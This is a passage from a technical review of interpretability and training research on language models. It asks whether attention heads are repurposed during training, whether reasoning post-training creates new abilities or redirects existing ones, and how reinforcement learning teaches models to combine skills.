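This correlation makes ablation results harder to interpret. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) found that ablating even a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32 per cent. Yin and Steinhardt suspected that such results came partly from heads with both properties. They therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa, in models with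 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads harmed in-context learning about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating the function-vector heads harmed it much more, and the gap widened with model size.

Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints from seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had earlier scored as high on induction as the specialised induction heads, though the paper doesn't give a count. These heads' induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose.

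No head in the models made the reverse change, from strong function-vector head to strong induction head. Timing may explain part of this, since induction heads had already formed by the time function-vector heads appeared.

In the training checkpoints, in-context learning began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared. Induction heads may therefore have been important for in-context learning early in training, even though the ablation results show that the larger models hardly need them for it once training is finished.

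### Repurposed or overwritten?

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that an attention head's induction role helps its function-vector role to form, though they label this as speculation. Alternatively, training may overwrite the head, erasing the old computation and building a new one that would have developed just as well in a head with no earlier use.

An overwritten head can still meet the three conditions for repurposing, but knowing its old use would not have helped anyone predict its new one. For forecasting, it matters whether the old computation contributed to the new one.

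Attention heads often change roles without any sign that the earlier role was useful. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the heads that the model OLMo-7B uses to recall facts, such as the capital of Canada. They classified each head by how widely it contributed, from nearly every word of a sentence to only the answer for a single fact. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The general heads were fairly stable, but the specialised ones changed often. Between 419 billion and 838 billion tokens of training, there were 427 switches from inactive to serving a single fact and 402 in the other direction.

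The fully trained model had only about a hundred single-fact heads, so many of these switches probably came from the same heads moving back and forth. A head counted as active if it took part in more than 10 per cent of the relevant predictions, so a small change could move it across the threshold. Even so, with this much turnover, a change of role is weak evidence of repurposing.

Yin and Steinhardt don't report whether induction heads became function-vector heads more often than other heads in the same layers did. A higher rate among induction heads would strengthen their results. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every function-vector head has to be an induction head first.

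However, function-vector heads in the finished models still scored higher on induction than most heads, which is hard to explain if training had completely erased the old computation. Yin and Steinhardt consider whether these heads combine induction with something else, and whether their induction scores fall because they now also attend to other things. They object that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage, which this explanation would not predict.

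The induction score is also incomplete because it measures where a head attends but not what the head writes to the residual stream. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training examples that promote induction heads, found that a measure based only on attention identified those examples less well than one that also included copying. A falling score therefore doesn't prove that a head has lost the ability to copy.

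The most direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop. Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work. The test may be difficult in larger models because other heads can compensate. In the *Mechanistic Data Attribution* experiments, the heads of a model with 14 million parameters mostly changed in the same direction, while in a model with 160 million parameters, some induction heads weakened and others strengthened.

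### Training on brackets before English

Researchers don't have to work out when a head was first used if they choose what the model learns first. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of brackets and then on English web text. Anything a head did at the end of the bracket stage was therefore learned before the model saw any English.

An opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket later, much as a subject needs a verb that agrees with it, however many words come between them. Of the four types of string the researchers compared, the most useful overall had 64 kinds of bracket and allowed pairs to cross, as in ( [ ) ]. Using 128 kinds made these strings even more useful.

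A model with a billion parameters normally needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain accuracy at predicting English. After bracket training, it needed 1.10 billion in total, a saving of

1 − 1.10/1.63 ≈ 33 per cent

The researchers tried four amounts of bracket training, from about 30 million to 260 million tokens, in a smaller model with 160 million parameters. With the crossing brackets, the smallest amount left the model better at English than the larger amounts did.

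Hu and colleagues tested whether any preliminary training would help, for example by bringing the weights into a better range. Training on random strings instead of brackets left the model slightly worse at English than no preliminary training. Strings that repeated themselves didn't help either. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the brackets but without the matching rule were less useful than real brackets, so at least part of the benefit came from the rule.

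To find out whether the model reused particular heads, the researchers took the smaller model at the end of bracket training and identified the half of its heads that best preserved its performance on brackets. They then trained the model on English and kept only those heads active by setting the others to their average output. The grammar test measures whether the model prefers sentences like "Only Bill would ever complain" to "Even Bill would ever complain". Lower loss means better prediction of English.

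| Heads left active after English training | Loss on English | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 3.74 | about 72% |
| The half chosen on brackets | 4.23 | 69.1% |
| A random half | 4.76 | 65.2% |
| The half not chosen on brackets | 5.90 | 58.3% |
| Guessing | – | 50% |

The heads chosen on brackets did clearly better than random heads. This makes it unlikely that English training erased the bracket circuits and built new ones in arbitrary places in the network, because the chosen heads should then have done no better than random ones.

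Bracket training may still have made some heads more influential, and English training may have built on them for that reason, regardless of what they computed. The chosen heads might also be useful in any model, perhaps because of the layers they are in. Training a model on English alone from the same starting weights and testing the same heads would help rule out this second possibility.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, warns that pruning can appear to find circuits that were never in the model. This is less of a worry here because the researchers chose the heads using brackets and tested them on English, so the pruning could not have fitted the selection to English grammar.

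The model also needed heads outside the bracket group. Switching off this other half of the heads lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 12 percentage points. Hu and colleagues suggest that these heads handle word forms, such as the difference between "broke" and "broken", which the model could not have learned from brackets.

### Evidence that the old computation survives

An earlier experiment tested more directly whether attention heads keep the same function. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, trained the language model T5 to rearrange sentences according to coded instructions, such as an instruction to reverse the order of a verb and its object. Some attention heads learned to look up the instruction that applied to each word. For example, one head attended from the object of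 a sentence to the instruction about objects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ten new combinations of rearrangements, replacing the instructions with adjustable vectors that the model had to learn. Stopping the relevant look-up heads from attending to these vectors reduced accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, while doing the same to random look-up heads reduced it by less than one point. When the researchers decoded the learned vectors using the original code, the result largely agreed with the correct instructions.

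If fine-tuning had replaced the old computation, it would be hard to explain why the new vectors follow the old code. But the new tasks were very similar to the old ones, so the heads needed little adaptation.

The results on more realistic tasks were mixed. With only 100 examples, the extra training raised T5's accuracy at turning active sentences into passive ones from 40.2 to 57.9 per cent, and blocking the look-up heads did more harm than blocking random heads. When the task was to rephrase a sentence to emphasise its verb, the extra training didn't improve accuracy, and blocking the look-up heads did no more harm than blocking random ones. The extra training therefore helped only where the model reused the heads, as one would expect if reuse caused the benefit. A third task, emphasising an adjective, fits the same pattern, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

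### Two strategies that share a layer

The best evidence against overwriting comes from moving weights between checkpoints. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two characters with their labels, followed by a new drawing of one of those characters.

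A network can solve this task in two ways. It can match the new drawing to the example and copy that example's label, which is in-context learning. Or it can recall the character's label from training, find it in the prompt and copy it. The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to tell these strategies apart. A network that matches drawings gives the swapped label, while one that recalls labels gives the label from training.

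The network first learned to match. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences it had both strategies, and then recall took over.

Both strategies need second-layer heads to copy a label from the prompt, but they differ in the first layer. For matching, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, which lets second-layer induction heads find the label that follows the matching character. For recall, first-layer heads attend to their own position instead.

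The researchers took the second-layer and output weights from the end of training and put them into earlier checkpoints. Except at the very start of training, this barely changed the network's behaviour, even at checkpoints where it relied on matching. Training had therefore not overwritten the second layer when the network changed strategy. The first layer's heads, however, changed what they attended to, and the network lost its ability to match, which looks much more like overwriting. A single change in behaviour can therefore involve overwriting one layer while preserving another.

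Singh and colleagues then tested whether sharing a layer helps a strategy develop. They trained new networks on prompts in which each character's label kept changing, so only matching could work. These networks learned very slowly. But a network learned to match quickly when the researchers gave it the second-layer and output weights from the end of the original run, when they were being used for recall, and kept those weights fixed.

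That result had another possible explanation, because the original network had also used matching earlier and its weights might have kept some trace of this. The researchers ruled this out by taking weights from a network trained only on prompts that required recall. Weights taken after between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences allowed a new network to learn matching, although they had never been used for it. Earlier and later weights did not. As with potentiation in the citrate experiment, a network's history determined whether a new ability could develop. Here, further training also removed that potential, probably because the second layer became too specialised for recall.

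These results complicate the question of which use of the second layer came first. The layer seems to have formed under pressure from both matching and recall, because matching developed quickly only when recall was also possible. Someone who looked only at the network's answers would conclude that the layer originally served matching and later switched to recall. Singh and colleagues call the relationship between the two strategies "coopetition" because they compete for the first layer and cooperate through the second.

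They reproduced it in a simple mathematical model. Let the vector a stand for the first-layer part that matching needs, d for the one that recall needs, and b and c for the parts they share. Asterisks mark the ideal values. The errors of the two strategies are

E(matching) = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E(recall) = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so an error reaches zero only when all three parts work together. Training minimises

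loss = [E(matching) + μ] × E(recall) + α‖a⊗d‖²

The last term penalises a network for keeping both a and d, which represents competition for the first layer. If μ is above zero, some loss remains even with perfect matching, but perfect recall can bring it to zero. The researchers gave d 160 entries and a only 20, which made recall slower to learn. In the simulation, a forms first and helps train b and c. Then d develops, and a falls back to zero while b and c remain.

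According to this model, matching should last if it is as good a solution as recall, which corresponds to setting μ to zero. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the new drawing identical to the one in the example, which made matching easier. The network then kept matching to the end of training. A 12-layer transformer also kept matching under these conditions, but this is weaker evidence because its matching had not completely faded when the drawings differed.

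A similar transplant could test Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture. Researchers could copy the induction heads from an early checkpoint into one new language model, copy other heads from the same layers into another, and see whether function-vector heads develop sooner in the first. In a large model, however, a transplanted head might fail merely because the weights around it had developed differently.

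## Does post-training create abilities or redirect existing ones?

Most research on what post-training adds to a base model concerns reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models often backtrack, writing something like "Wait" partway through a solution and then trying a different approach, which base models rarely do.

### A direction that makes only one model backtrack

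Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim of repurposing in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation, fine-tuning Llama on solutions written by a much larger reasoning model, R1.

The distilled model worked through 300 problems, and another model, GPT-4o, marked the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both Llama and the distilled model over this text and recorded the residual stream at layer 10. For each model they calculated

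v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

"Shortly before" meant about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the previous sentence. A vector taken from "Wait" itself might have represented little more than that word.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score close to 0. The steering result is more important than this similarity, some of which is expected because one model started as a copy of the other and both processed the same text.

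Ward and colleagues also tried steering with random noise, the average activation, an amplified copy of the current activation, and vectors for two other kinds of reasoning step. All of these had much less effect, although noise made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. The base model's vector didn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so later layers must turn it into backtracking.

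This is good evidence that the distilled model can respond to a direction that existed before fine-tuning. The evidence doesn't fully meet the three conditions for repurposing, because nobody knows what the base model used the direction for. Ward and colleagues suspect it represents something more abstract than backtracking. It might, for example, mark doubt about the previous step, which would help a base model predict what a human would write next.

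It is also unclear how much backtracking depends on this direction. The direction was often present when the model did not backtrack, and sometimes absent when it did. Ward and colleagues think it may be one of several signals that work together. They built on *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, in which Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reduced backtracking by subtracting a similar vector, but they had calculated that vector from the reasoning models. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and describe their result as mainly an existence proof.

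Backtracking is also only part of what makes reasoning models better, so explaining it would not explain reasoning as a whole. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) labelled 15,282 responses from 15 models. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of responses, compared with 3 to 15 per cent for similar models without reasoning training. Among text-only models, responses with self-correction were right 12 percentage points more often than those without it. Responses whose confidence matched the strength of their reasoning were right 80 points more often than those whose confidence did not, but reasoning training hardly increased this trait. The 80-point figure may be inflated, because the model that labelled the responses could see the correct answers.

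### Learning when to use a skill

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) later tested a broader hypothesis, that base models already have the skills reasoning requires and post-training teaches them when to use each one. The team tried to reproduce the reasoning model's performance using the base model.

They first used a small auxiliary network to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning mechanism, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model's next token towards the one the reasoning model would have chosen.

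They then combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. If both prefer the same next token, the hybrid uses it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category applies, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. The base model still chooses the token. The researchers measured success as

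gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

where each term is an accuracy on maths problems. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap on average. The paper gives 11 per cent for distilled models, but that average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent.

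The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. The accuracies below are for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 is a harder set.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model accuracy | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 59.8% |
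| R1-Distill-32B | Demonstrations | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 31.8% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Demonstrations, then reward | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29.1% | 14.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The way each method changes the weights makes this plausible. Training on a demonstration y\* moves the weights in the direction

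∇ log p(y\*)

where p(y\*) is the probability that the model gives to the demonstration. A simple form of reinforcement learning instead uses the average of

r(y) ∇ log p(y)

over the model's own attempts y, where r(y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every attempt fails, the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reward therefore builds on things the model already does occasionally, while a demonstration can push it towards text it would almost never write. This limit applies to each update, not to a whole training run. Thousands of updates may make a behaviour common enough to reward even if the base model almost never produced it.

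The difference has other possible explanations. The reward-trained model may have stayed closer to its base model, since its hybrid needed steering on about 12 per cent of tokens, compared with about 23 per cent for the distilled model. A few vectors may be enough to close a small gap between the models but not a larger one of the same kind. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may have failed to find suitable vectors for the distilled models. The size of the improvement doesn't explain the difference, because the three models in the table improved by similar amounts.

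Distillation also differs from reinforcement learning in the source of the training text, since the distilled models imitated R1 while the reward-trained models learned from their own attempts. A model fine-tuned on its own correct solutions might resemble the reward-trained models, even though it was trained on demonstrations.

A high recovery doesn't prove that the base model already had the mechanisms, either. The researchers trained the vectors to imitate the reasoning model, which also runs throughout and decides when to steer, so some of its ability could enter the hybrid through those decisions. Control experiments on two of the reward-trained models make this less worrying, because they show that the reasoning model's timing was not enough without the right vectors. The full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap in both models. With randomly chosen categories it recovered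 20 to 28 per cent, and with random directions the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

Ward and colleagues studied one of the four distilled pairs, and that pair's hybrid recovered essentially none of the gap on any of the three tests. This is compatible with their result, because fine-tuning may have reused an old direction while building the circuit that turns it into backtracking. That would also explain why the direction doesn't produce backtracking in the base model. The ability would then combine an old part with a new one, much as butterfly eyespots combine an old gene network with newer connections.

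### Changing 4 per cent of the tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) provides more evidence that timing matters. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4 per cent of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent.

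Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, alone raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent. The trained model also writes "Wait" nearly six times per response. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule, which put it at the wrong moments, accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent.

The timing of words like "Wait" is only a small part of the difference, however. In a sample of successful solutions to problems the base model had failed, about three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. Each substitution also alters everything the base model writes afterwards, so changing 4 per cent of the tokens may substantially change the reasoning.

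### Fine-tuning that improves an old circuit

Earlier evidence suggests that training on demonstrations doesn't always install new mechanisms. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt lists what is in seven boxes, for example that the apple is in Box F, and the model completes a sentence about the contents of one box. The base model got 66 per cent right, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than on box problems got 82 per cent.

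The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that could do the task in the base model. When they ablated all the other heads in the fine-tuned models, the ones trained on arithmetic still scored 72 and 73 per cent, whereas random sets of heads scored about 1 per cent. The heads in the circuit also had the same roles as in the base model. Some located the right object by its position in the text, and others fetched its name.

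Prakash and colleagues patched activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model to find out what had improved. Patching the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models.

This improves an existing circuit rather than repurposing it, because the 72 heads did the same job before and after. The arithmetic models' own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Some of the additional heads may have been repurposed, but showing this would require knowing what they did in the base model.

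Prakash and colleagues studied one task, and the arithmetic data contained no examples of that task. R1's solutions, by contrast, demonstrate the kind of reasoning that the distilled models acquired. Demonstrations may therefore install new mechanisms mainly when a model cannot yet do what they demonstrate, though these studies don't test that directly.

### Can the base model already solve the problems?

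Other researchers have looked at the models' answers rather than their internal parts. They reason that if a base model can solve a problem in at least one of many attempts, reinforcement learning didn't create the ability to solve it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

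Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@100. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 80 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 40 per cent, but average pass@100 falls from over 99 per cent to 50 per cent. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version during a training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 gradually fell.

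Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The pattern was the same in programming tasks, where it is very hard to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

They also measured how surprising the base model found the trained model's solutions, using perplexity. For a solution of T tokens,

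perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(token)]

where each probability depends on the tokens before it. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical ones, so the base model could plausibly have written them. This test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Distillation gave a different result, raising pass@k well above the base model's at every k, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that it adds something new.

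Companies rarely disclose all the data used to pretrain their base models, so it is hard to tell where a behaviour came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining small models on known mixtures of data. The mixtures included maths solutions in several recognisable formats, some in code and some in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, the models quickly came to use mostly one of these formats.

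Reinforcement learning sometimes made a less common format dominant. Before reinforcement learning, one model wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in one format and 28 per cent in another, but it soon used the second almost exclusively. The dominant format was usually the one in which the model was most accurate, but a similar model pretrained on more of the first format settled on that one even though it was less accurate. In both cases reinforcement learning amplified a format from pretraining, but the researchers could not have relied on how often the base model used each format to predict which one.

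### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something

Several studies disagree with Yue and colleagues. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent, though some repeat runs failed, and it also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

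Bansal and colleagues infer that the earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing that others have attributed to reinforcement learning. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their maths experiments and still found narrowing. However, commercial base models may have seen many worked solutions during pretraining, which could have a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than that to catch up.

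The amount of training may matter as well. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Short training mostly improved the format of a model's answers, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used pass@k to find problems near or beyond a model's limit, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose above the base model's. But the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, so the gain came partly from demonstrations.

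Grading only the final answer can also hide an improvement in reasoning. If a base model reaches a right answer through bad reasoning, pass@k still counts it as a success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves reasoning from early in training, even when the reward depends only on the answer.

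The choice of problems limits what these comparisons can show. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME when given 1,024 attempts. A post-trained model could hardly do better on those tests, even if it had learned new abilities.

### Why pass@k cannot identify the mechanism

Even a perfect measurement of pass@k would not show whether training had built new parts. Language models give every possible token some probability, so any base model would produce any solution given enough attempts. Whether a solution counts as already available depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore distinguishes what a base model supports from pass@k, which is one way to measure it.

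Pass@k can rise sharply without new circuits. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the proof in one attempt is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and its pass@256 is about 0.02 per cent. If training makes each step 95 per cent reliable, the chance per attempt rises to about 36 per cent and pass@256 to almost 100 per cent. By this measure the model has gained a new ability, but it may have done so by using the same circuits more reliably. It might also have learned to combine skills it already had.

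A high pass@k in the base model also doesn't show that training reused the parts behind those successes. Training could build a different circuit that reaches the same answers more reliably. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, for example, a small Qwen model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, so by this measure it already had the ability. The researchers also identified a small set of features that mattered for arithmetic reasoning, but strengthening these features by adding them directly to the base model recovered only a small fraction of the improvement.

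Zhang and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on the simplest version of the view that reinforcement learning only makes likely solutions likelier. They used a sampling method that favours whole solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability. This method recovered roughly a fifth of the improvement from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, but on the harder AIME problems it was no better than always taking the most probable token.

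Zhang and colleagues also found that a trained model's own pass@k can understate what it learned. At 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 per cent of the AIME problems, but the base model solved 67.5 per cent when 4 per cent of its tokens were replaced with the trained model's choices. Those choices were more useful when the rest of the text kept the base model's variety. Because their method combines two models, Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that training created new ways of reasoning.

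A better test of mechanism would start with the base model's rare successes. Researchers could find the components those successes depend on, then check whether the trained model needs the same components for the same problems. If it does, training probably made an existing circuit more reliable. If the trained model depends on other components, researchers could ablate those in the base model to see whether they already had a different use. This would distinguish repurposing from new construction, although, as usual, it would be hard to test every earlier use.

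## When can a model combine skills it already has into a new ability?

A model can get much better at a task without getting better at any of its steps. Suppose the task takes k steps. At each one, the model chooses the right operation with probability r and carries it out correctly with probability q. If the steps are independent and the model never recovers from a mistake,

P(success) = (qr)^k

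With q = 0.99 and k = 4, a model that chooses correctly half the time (r = 0.5) succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. Raising r to 0.95 lifts this to 78 per cent, although the model carries out each operation no better than before. Testing each operation separately would give 99 per cent in both cases.

The same arithmetic limits what can be taught by reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to reward. If r is 0.1, a two-step task succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, and 16 attempts have about a 15 per cent chance of including a success. For a five-step task, 16 attempts have about a 0.016 per cent chance. A model may therefore learn to combine skills from short problems but learn nothing from long ones.

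A model can learn to carry out several methods without learning when to use each one. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited one type of puzzle, but at first the model picked between them at random. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on longer puzzles from 47.0 to 95.7 per cent, mostly because the model learned which method to use. Models taught only one method reached 50.8 and 58.3 per cent.

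Some combinations are also harder to choose correctly than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their base models could write expressions of every form the researchers checked, but very rarely used a form on the puzzles it would solve. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88 per cent of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, as in (A + B)/(C + D), and 61 per cent of the time when it wrote expressions like A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues suggest that the second kind is harder because the model must commit to the division before writing the complicated part that follows.

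### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function alone. It saw the definitions only while producing example solutions. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions.

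The model then practised problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) and was rewarded only for the right final string. The researchers tested it on functions it had learned in the first stage but that were not used in the second. Its accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 per cent on problems with three functions, and from 1 to 15 per cent on problems with four, although its practice problems had used at most two.

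Two controls show that this required both practice on two-function problems and reinforcement learning. In the first, the model practised only single functions. It then solved about 90 per cent of single-function problems, less than 25 per cent of two-function problems and almost none of the longer ones. The second kept the two-function problems but replaced reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which researchers sample a model's solutions and train it to imitate the correct ones. The model then solved 15 per cent of two-function problems, compared with 64 per cent after reinforcement learning, and never more than 2.6 per cent of three-function problems.

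The model's mistakes also changed. Before training on combinations, it left out some of the functions in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, and misread how they fitted together in over a third. Afterwards it never left out a function, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly. In terms of the formula, r had risen and q had become the main obstacle.

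Some of this skill carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned Countdown's basic arithmetic solved 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20 per cent, and including two-function problems raised it to 35 per cent. No model had reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. A model that could combine string functions but had not learned the basic arithmetic failed completely. The benefit shrank quickly on harder puzzles, and the best model solved only about 6 per cent of four-number puzzles.

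These results are good evidence that practice at combining separate skills can make them usable together. They are weaker evidence that combining was new to the model, because Llama must have seen many nested functions in code during pretraining and could already solve many two-function problems if it had enough attempts. The string problems also state which function to apply next, so the model can choose correctly by reading the notation, which is much easier than planning a proof.

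Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) made a similar criticism and avoided the problem by pretraining a small model from scratch. The model learned only rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, and the pretrained model solved none of the hardest in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge rules, for example by rewriting "bae" as "a" in one step.

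The token limit makes the pretrained model look less able than it was, since its usual method could not fit within the limit. But the merged steps were new combinations of old ones that did not appear in the pretraining data. Rejection fine-tuning also produced some merged steps, along with many more invalid ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate everything in a successful solution, including steps that broke the rules and happened not to matter. Their reinforcement learning method compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

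### How much practice at combining does a model need?

A model may need very few combined examples once it has the separate skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on biographies of invented people. The two skills were recalling facts from the biographies and reading new facts in the prompt, and combined questions needed both. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model had to remember.

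A model fine-tuned on about 181,000 combined questions got 90 per cent of test questions right when they followed familiar patterns, but only 18 per cent when they involved a type of relation, such as "advisor", that no training question had used. A model fine-tuned on the two skills separately started lower, at 35 per cent on familiar patterns, but reinforcement learning on combined questions nearly doubled its accuracy at every level of difficulty. Models that had only one of the skills improved much less.

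Fifty combined examples were enough to improve the two-skill model significantly, with either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. With 12,800 examples, less than a tenth of the full set, it matched the average accuracy of the model fine-tuned on the full set.

What the model could already do makes the fifty examples less surprising. Cheng and colleagues describe recall and reading as "atomic" skills, but the training questions for each involved chains of two to five facts. The model had therefore already practised linking facts and only had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt. It also answered between 24 and 35 per cent of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning began, so there were plenty of correct answers to reward.

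Practising single operations is often not enough for a model to learn to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. One version of each model practised single operations, and another practised whole sequences. Practising single operations improved those operations but did not reliably help with sequences, while practising sequences improved both. The pattern held in three models from different families, and a small test in which models had to call software tools gave a similar result.

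The gap was widest on tasks that required the model to work on several branches and then merge the results. Every version was nearly perfect at the single operations, but the one trained only on those fell to almost zero on longer tasks. Extra practice at the single operations can't explain this result, because there was hardly any room to improve at them. The models trained on sequences may have had more such practice, since each sequence contains several operations.

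He and colleagues explain part of the gap mathematically. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations, and define

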